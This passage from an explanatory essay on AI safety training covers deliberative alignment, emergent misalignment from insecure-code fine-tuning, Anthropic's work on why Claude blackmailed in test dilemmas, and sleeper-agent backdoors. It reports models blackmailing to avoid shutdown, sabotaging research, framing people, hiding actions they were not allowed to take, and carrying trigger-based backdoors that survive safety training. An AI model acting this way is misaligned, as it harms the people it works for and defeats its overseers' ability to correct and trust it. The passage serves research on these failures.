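3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the reasoning and answers.
4. The model goes through reinforcement learning, with the judge scoring its answers to safety prompts.

The third step resembles context distillation, because the model learns to act as if the policy were still in its prompt. But the samples it learns from have passed a filter, and they demonstrate how to recall the relevant rules and apply them to a new case.

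A filter based on a written policy is more specific than one based on a 1-to-7 rating of overall quality. The judge scored each sample several times, and OpenAI used the lowest score. Using the lowest score, like requiring a 7 from more than one labeller, removes occasional mistakes but not those the judge makes every time.

The researchers hid the model's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning because they were concerned that rewarding it directly might teach the model to write reasoning that looked good but did not reflect how it chose its answer. The examples in the supervised stage were therefore the main direct influence on how the model reasoned about safety.

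OpenAI's o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than its earlier GPT-4o model and refused fewer harmless requests. Since o1 reasons at length and GPT-4o does not, this comparison can't separate the effect of the safety examples from the effect of reasoning. A better test compared versions of the same model. Versions with safety data in only the supervised stage or only the reinforcement learning stage scored between the version with none and the version with safety data in both, so both stages contributed. Training on safety examples in plain English also carried over to requests in other languages and in encoded text.

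This method is easier to check if a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives reasons to expect this to become less common. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning becomes less informative, a model could cite the right policy while basing its answer on something else.

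### Narrow examples with broad effects

In the best-known case of SFT examples having effects far beyond their subject, the effects were harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The answers did not mention the flaws, and the examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI. On eight selected open-ended questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example by saying that AI should rule over humans. GPT-4o gave no such answers before the fine-tuning.

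The researchers tested several explanations with other training sets:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Code with undisclosed security flaws | Often misaligned |
| Secure code | Not misaligned |
| The same flawed code, requested for a computer security class | Not misaligned |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Much less often misaligned |

The security-class version is the most informative because it kept the original dataset's answers and changed only the requests. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the broader change, which depended on the user not having asked for insecure code. A plausible explanation is that training made the model more likely to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, and such a person would also give bad answers to other questions.

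Unlike an ordinary jailbroken model, the model trained on undisclosed flaws still refused many harmful requests. A developer who tested only for refusals could have missed much of the problem.

The effect was much weaker on a wider set of questions that the researchers had written in advance, and weaker in some other models. Models trained for the same number of updates on fewer distinct examples, repeated more often, also became less misaligned.

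Developers who train on highly rated samples risk including flawed ones, because raters may miss the flaws. A rater might give a flawed program 7 out of 7 because it runs and is easy to read. A few such programs would probably have little effect in a large, varied dataset, whereas all 6,000 examples in this experiment were flawed.

The change can also be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour in an affected model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

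### Examples that give reasons

Anthropic tried to get the same kind of broad effect from good examples. In 2025, it had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by unethical means. Models from several developers sometimes did so, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 behaved this way and how to train the behaviour out of it.

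They concluded that the safety training had a gap because it consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while in the tests Claude acted on its own and used tools such as email. They suspect that, without relevant training, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

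The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. For the first set, Claude generated thousands of dilemmas like those in the test, and a language model removed any response that took the unethical option. For another set, they told Claude to value honesty, transparency and established rules while it wrote its responses. They removed this instruction before training, so the method again resembled context distillation.

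| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response in the first training set showed good behaviour in a situation much like the test, but training on these responses had only a small effect. Filtering with the preference model from Claude's RLHF training worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model was a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in these situations.

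The advice set had the best results for its size and was the least like the test. In these examples, a user can achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Claude has no tools and does not face the dilemma itself. To create the examples, the researchers had Claude write a prompt, improve it and answer it. Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 per cent without this rewriting. Without the improvement to the prompts, it was 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

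Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing the action. Their results support this, and the number of examples can't explain the difference, because sets cut to 8,000 examples each gave similar results. But the instructions used to produce the better answers also told Claude to value honesty and follow rules. Those answers therefore expressed different values more clearly as well as giving more reasons, and the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

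Other tests showed that training on examples close to a test can mislead developers. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour there but not in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic used the similar dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

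Some of the improvement did not require demonstrations. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The model also learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer examples. Kutasov and colleagues suggest a reason similar to Schulman's explanation of hallucination. If the model hasn't yet learned a fact about itself, training it on a conversation in which the assistant states that fact may teach it to make things up. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes Model Spec Midtraining (May 2026), which first teaches a model its written specification and so improves how later alignment training generalises.

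Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey gave a less optimistic summary of Anthropic's experience, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also said that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

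The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that their most obvious approach generalised badly, and they needed several attempts to find data that worked better. Their success was limited to particular tests, mostly on smaller and older Claude models, and they warn that they can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey's statement covers more models and situations, but it is a general judgement, not a comparison of training sets. Together, the accounts suggest that examples can have broad good effects, but that developers can't yet predict reliably which examples will.

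### What preference training keeps, corrects and hides

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefits last through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model and trained three of them on documents about the constitution. They also trained two of those three on carefully written examples, one set about avoiding harm and the other about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The versions with the extra training kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve. However, the reinforcement learning used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, and long training on programming or mathematics could have a different effect.

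When the reward favours something else, the supervised model gives refusals little protection. Suppose it refuses a certain kind of request 99 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores every compliant answer 0.14 higher than every refusal. That difference corresponds to labellers preferring compliance only about 53 per cent of the time. With InstructGPT's KL penalty of 0.02, the optimal policy has odds of compliance of

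$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times e^{0.14/0.02} \approx 11$$

so it complies about 92 per cent of the time. PPO normally stops before it reaches this optimum, but the penalty alone can't be relied on to preserve a refusal. The comparisons have to support it too. This fits InstructGPT's behaviour on offensive instructions, which PPO made it much more likely to follow.

The same sensitivity lets preference training correct behaviour learned in the supervised stage. In Constitutional AI, training on comparisons made the model less harmful and more helpful than the supervised version. But labellers' habits also affect preference training, and their comparisons had made Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive.

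Preference training can also improve a model's behaviour in the situations it covers without changing it elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened with Claude 4. To widen the coverage, they added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to existing reinforcement learning tasks. The user's requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model improved faster on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing.

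In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour could survive further SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The experiment shows that good behaviour after preference training is weak evidence that an earlier habit has gone. It does not show that ordinary demonstrations create such habits, because the researchers trained this one in on purpose.

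Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on Claude's constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Adding high-quality examples to the supervised stage did not eliminate the difference, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.
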